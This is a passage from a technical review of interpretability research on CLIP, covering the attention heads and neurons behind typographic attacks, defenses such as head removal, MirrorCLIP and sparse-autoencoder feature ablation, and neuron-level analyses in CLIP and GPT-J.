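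| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy with misleading words | After removing the heads | With the words blurred instead | Change on ordinary photographs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% | +0.6 points |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% | −0.2 points |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% | −0.3 points |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% | −0.7 points |
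| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% | −0.3 points |

ViT-G gained the most, at 22.06 points. On two other collections of ordinary photographs, the largest losses were 1.7 points for aircraft and 1.2 points for food, both in ViT-L.

Blurring the words shows roughly how well each model does when it can't read them. In ViT-B, removing eight heads gained 19.9 points, or 92 percent of the 21.6 points gained by blurring. In ViT-G the share was only 67 percent, so much of the words' influence must reach the answer through other heads. Blurring is the better defense on this test, as Hufe and colleagues acknowledge, but it requires running a text detector on every picture.

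The researchers had chosen the heads partly for their effect on printed words, so a gain on similar pictures was to be expected. Accuracy also rose by 9 to 31 points on three collections of photographed handwritten notes, which is more convincing. Removing the heads made the models worse at reading. On a test of recognizing words cropped from photographs, ViT-B's accuracy fell from 55.5 to 25.0 percent and ViT-H's from 63.5 to 51.3 percent. The heads therefore account for much of CLIP's ability to read, but not all of it.

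In another experiment, the researchers kept the heads and changed only their attention weights. They set the weight on the class token itself to a chosen value α and rescaled the rest to add up to 1 − α. With α = 0.4, the head in the earlier example would give 0.45 to the text and 0.15 to the other patches. Raising α reduced the effect of the misleading words on the answer, and lowering it increased the effect. This change in both directions is good evidence that the heads play a causal role.

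The weakness also affects a CLIP-based model for diagnosing skin lesions. Misleading words lowered its accuracy on one melanoma dataset from 84.1 to 62.1 percent, and removing heads chosen for that model raised it back to 81.4 percent.

So the effect of written words has a fairly precise location in these models. The images of 2021 could not have revealed it, because Goh and colleagues made images for neurons, while these are heads in layers that their convolutional model doesn't have. But the experiment doesn't show that neurons are unimportant for reading, because Hufe and colleagues considered only heads for removal and left the patches' lists unchanged. Something has to turn the strokes at those patches into a representation of a word before a head can pass it on, and neurons may well do this. Leaving the patches' lists unchanged also limits the defense, since some assistants built on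 CLIP use those lists as well as the class token.

### Separating the word from the object

If heads add the word to a class token that also describes the object, the two should be separable in the finished embedding. Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, first measured how closely they are connected. They used only CLIP's image encoder to match ImageNet photographs with pictures of written category names. The right name was the closest match for 10.6 percent of the photographs, compared with 0.1 percent by chance. The embedding of a picture of a written word therefore contains some of the word's meaning, as one would expect from multimodal neurons.

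CLIP can also read meaningless strings. Given an image of random letters, it picked the right string out of 20,000 candidates 62 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for real words. The embedding must therefore represent spelling somewhat independently of meaning.

To remove the spelling, they trained a table of numbers W that shortens the embedding from 512 numbers to 256. Training rewarded W for giving a photograph similar embeddings with and without an added word, and for no longer matching pictures of words with their text. A penalty on the size of

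I − WWᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, kept W close to a plain projection, which discards some directions and leaves the others undistorted. On 180 photographs of objects with misleading labels, accuracy rose from 49.4 to 77.2 percent. The cost was considerable, since accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 56.7 to 50.4 percent. A projection trained for the opposite purpose needed only 64 numbers to match pictures of real words with their text 92 percent of the time, better than the full embedding.

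In *CLIP in Mirror*, Wang, Yang and colleagues used a method that requires no training. A dog in a mirror still looks like a dog, but most written words become illegible. The researchers compared the embeddings of each picture and its mirror image. Across ten datasets, the average cosine similarity between the two was 0.98 for ordinary pictures and 0.82 for pictures with added words.

Their method, MirrorCLIP, treats a number in the embedding as textual if its sign changes when the picture is mirrored. For recognizing objects, it uses

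X′ + X ⊙ M

where M is 1 for the numbers whose sign stays the same and 0 for the rest. For example, if X = (3, 1, −2) and X′ = (3, −1, −1), only the middle number changes sign, so M = (1, 0, 1) and the result is (6, −1, −3).

The method raised average accuracy on photographs of real labels from 47.4 to 68.7 percent, with no loss on ordinary pictures. It also raised accuracy from 37.8 to 74.2 percent on RN50x4, the convolutional model that Goh and colleagues used for most of their work. The method fails for words such as "mom" that look almost the same in a mirror.

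Most of the benefit comes from mirroring the image. Across thirteen sets of attacks, using X′ alone gave 56.0 percent accuracy, slightly more than the full formula's 54.4. Wang and colleagues still preferred the formula because an attacker could defeat mirroring alone by writing backwards. The comparison also serves as a control, since mirrored writing has the same size, color and stroke width as ordinary writing and covers just as much of the picture. The attacks therefore depend mainly on CLIP being able to read the word, not on the word hiding part of the object.

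Both methods support the critics' argument that CLIP represents the apple as well as the "iPod" label. But the methods work on the final embedding, so they don't show what each neuron contributed to it.

### Three ways to measure a neuron's effect

*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) compares three ways of measuring how a neuron in a vision transformer affects the embedding. It mainly studies OpenAI's ViT-B/32, which has 12 layers.

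A neuron's direct effect is what it adds to the class token, which the network's last step turns into part of the embedding. This effect is negligible because it hardly varies from one picture to another.

Its second-order effect travels through later attention heads. If the neuron has activation pᵢ at position i and adds pᵢw to the list there, this effect is

Σ pᵢ aᵢ (P V w)

summed over all positions and all later heads, where P turns the class token into the embedding. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 at one patch, and two later heads give this patch weights of 0.3 and 0.1. If the neuron's signal counts 1 toward "dog" after passing through one head and −0.5 after passing through the other, it adds 2 × 0.3 × 1 − 2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5. If both heads gave the patch no weight, the neuron would add nothing by this route, however strongly it fired.

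Gandelsman and colleagues call the last measure the indirect effect. They compute it by ordinary ablation, replacing the neuron's activation with its average. It includes the neuron's influence on later neurons and on the heads' weights.

They ablated all the neurons in layer 9 at once and measured ImageNet accuracy. Materzyńska and colleagues had measured 63.4 percent for the intact model. Replacing the neurons' activations with averages lowered accuracy to 52.3 percent, and replacing only their second-order effects lowered it to 29.6 percent.

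Removing only the neurons' second-order effect does more damage than removing all of their influence because the second-order ablation edits the final sum and holds everything else fixed, while the ordinary ablation lets later layers respond. Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the smaller loss under ordinary ablation to self-repair, the compensation that *The Hydra Effect* describes in language models. Alternatively, the same neurons may also affect the embedding by routes that partly cancel their second-order effect, so that removing this effect alone leaves the opposing effects uncancelled. In either case, the 52.3 percent from ordinary ablation is the better measure of how well the network works without information from these neurons, and the 29.6 percent from second-order ablation reflects how much of the final embedding normally arrives through this one route.

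The second-order effects were largest for neurons in layers 8 to 10. Each neuron's effect was significant for fewer than 2 percent of the pictures and pointed in nearly the same direction every time, so replacing it with a fixed direction, scaled for each picture, hardly changed the model's accuracy.

### Describing neurons in words

A neuron's direction lies in the same space as CLIP's caption embeddings, so it is possible to describe it in words. Gandelsman and colleagues approximated each direction r by a weighted sum of text embeddings,

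r ≈ Σ γⱼ tⱼ

with only a few of the weights γⱼ different from zero. The texts came from the 30,000 most common English words, or from about 28,000 descriptions of pictures written by ChatGPT.

For one neuron, the top words were "snowy", "frost", "closings" and "advent". For another, they were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and the pictures on which it had the largest effect showed both cars and boats. The second neuron seems to be polysemantic, like many neurons in InceptionV1. These lists are only excerpts, since coming close to the model's original accuracy took 128 texts per neuron.

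These words describe what a neuron pushes the embedding toward, whereas the names Goh and colleagues gave neurons in the 2021 catalog mostly describe what activates them.

To test the descriptions, the researchers used them to design pictures that CLIP should misclassify. To make it classify a ship as a truck, they took the 100 neurons in layers 8 to 10 that best distinguish a ship caption from a truck caption, and collected the 25 words that counted most in those neurons' descriptions. A language model wrote scenes that contained a ship and as many of these words as possible, but no truck. An image generator then produced 100 pictures. The researchers removed any that lacked a ship or contained a truck, and tested which of the two captions CLIP matched to each remaining picture.

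| Object and wrong answer | Words from the chosen neurons | Words from random neurons | Words closest to the wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Horse, taken for an automobile | 5.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Dog, taken for a deer | 22.7 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Bird, taken for a frog | 8.0 | 0.3 | 5.0 |
| Ship, taken for a truck | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ship, taken for an automobile | 7.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The figures are successes per 100 pictures, averaged over three runs. The rates are low compared with those for written words, but CLIP rarely confuses a ship with a truck, and no other method in the comparison succeeded even once on that task. Words from descriptions based on the indirect effect also did worse, with between 0 and 6.3 successes. Only the result for birds and frogs is unclear, because it varied a lot between runs.

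So the descriptions predict some CLIP mistakes that few people would guess. The test doesn't show that the chosen neurons cause those mistakes, because it changed the pictures, not the neurons. Some pictures may also have contained writing. The instructions to the language model suggested a sign with the word "Paris" as one way to depict the city, and a sign can work as a typographic attack. Silencing the 100 neurons and running the successful pictures again would be a direct test.

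### Steering combinations of neurons

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, intervened on features instead of single neurons. They trained sparse autoencoders with 49,152 features per layer on ViT-B/32, whose layers output 768 numbers per position. They then set one feature at a time to a very high activation at every patch and measured how this changed the probabilities CLIP assigned to a list of 5,000 words.

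A feature's score is about 1 if all the probability moves to a single word and 1/n if it spreads evenly over n words. A feature counts as steerable if it scores above 0.1. In a sample of 12,000 features from one of the last layers, 1,322 (11 percent) were steerable, and about 100 moved nearly all the probability to one word, as a "dragon" feature did for "dragon". Across the deeper layers, 10 to 15 percent of features were steerable.

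The other features may have little effect on the output, or may act only together with others. Joseph and colleagues also note that such extreme activations may push the network outside its normal range. This concern applies to the successes too, because a feature that can force the answer "dragon" at a huge activation may do much less at the activations real pictures produce.

They report that features gave access to about 550 of the 5,000 words, and the network's neurons to only about 50. Both figures come from samples of a quarter of the units, or roughly 12,000 features and fewer than 200 neurons. Features reached about eleven times as many words with about 64 times as many units. The autoencoder gives researchers more units to steer with, but an individual feature was no more likely to be steerable than a neuron.

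To defend against typographic attacks, the researchers selected features in the last layer that were more active when a photograph had a word printed on it, then added features with similar directions. This gave 495 features, about 1 percent of the total. Setting them to zero lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points. It raised accuracy from 54 to 79 percent on the 180 labeled photographs collected by Materzyńska and colleagues, but by only 4 and 6 points on two other collections.

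Defense-Prefix, an earlier defense, adds a learned token to the captions and leaves the image encoder unchanged. It outperformed feature removal on two of the three datasets and did slightly worse on the third.

Removing features also worked in a test unrelated to text. CLIP can confuse hair color with gender in portraits, and suppressing features for blond hair raised accuracy for the worst-affected group from 77.8 to as much as 81.1 percent. Suppressing neurons selected in the same way made almost no difference. This fits the idea that the network represents such attributes with combinations of neurons.

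### Captions that lose their subject

The clearest ablation of neurons called "multimodal" was done outside CLIP. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) studied GPT-J, a language model trained only on text. A separate network, trained on images without any text, encoded each picture, and a single trained layer converted its output into input for GPT-J. The combined system can write image captions.

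For each picture, the researchers took the first noun in the caption and estimated how much every neuron in GPT-J contributed to that word. They calculated this score by multiplying activation by gradient, a method Rajaram and colleagues later used for the car circuit. They also identified the words that each neuron's outgoing weights promote. One high-scoring neuron responded to parts of pictures showing horses and promoted words such as "horses" and "racing". Here "multimodal" means that a neuron responds to something in a picture and promotes related words, whereas Goh and colleagues used the term differently.

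Setting the 6,400 highest-scoring neurons to zero, about 1.4 percent of the total, lowered the noun's probability by 80 percent on average. Removing the same number of random neurons from the same layers hardly changed it. Removing 100 high-scoring neurons also changed one caption from "a man and his horse" to "the soldiers on the road", and removing 800 changed another from "a cake with a message written on it" to "a cake".

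Some loss was expected because the researchers chose the neurons for their estimated effect on that noun. The changes in the captions are more informative because the meaning often shifted only slightly, as when "a dog with a cat" became "a tiger". Removing these neurons therefore seems to take away particular content before it destroys the ability to write a caption. But the experiment removed hundreds of neurons at once, so it doesn't show that a concept depends on any one of them.

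### The neurons of 2021

A search found no experiment that switched off the neurons Goh and colleagues had named, such as the Spider-Man or finance neuron, and measured how CLIP's answers changed. The closest study, by Bu and Gandelsman, used two larger convolutional models from the same family, mainly RN50x16. They ablated many neurons at once and tested the model on ImageNet, without typographic attacks.

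Their starting point is that the embedding of a convolutional CLIP is a sum. Every neuron in the last layer contributes through every head of the final attention layer, so the total is

Σ rₙₕ

over all neurons n and heads h, where rₙₕ is what neuron n adds through head h. Each of these pairs adds to the embedding in nearly one direction. A whole neuron doesn't, because different heads can turn the same activation into different things. For instance, one neuron responded to butterflies in general, but its contribution through one of the heads was largest for clothing with butterflies on it.

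When the researchers kept a fixed fifth of the pairs and replaced the rest with their averages, accuracy fell only about 5 points from 70.7 percent. Keeping the most important tenth of the pairs gave accuracy nearly 38 points higher than keeping the most important tenth of the neurons. A small set of whole neurons is evidently not enough for this task, which gives some reason to doubt that any single neuron from the 2021 catalog determines many of CLIP's answers.

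A researcher could use the same sum to run the missing experiment with little computation. For a picture of a dog covered in dollar signs, they could add up the finance neuron's contributions to the match with "piggy bank" and compare the total with the contributions of all the other neurons. This calculation holds the attention heads' weights fixed, although they also depend on the neurons. Setting the finance neuron to zero and rerunning the final attention layer would account for this dependence and show whether CLIP's answer changes back to the dog.
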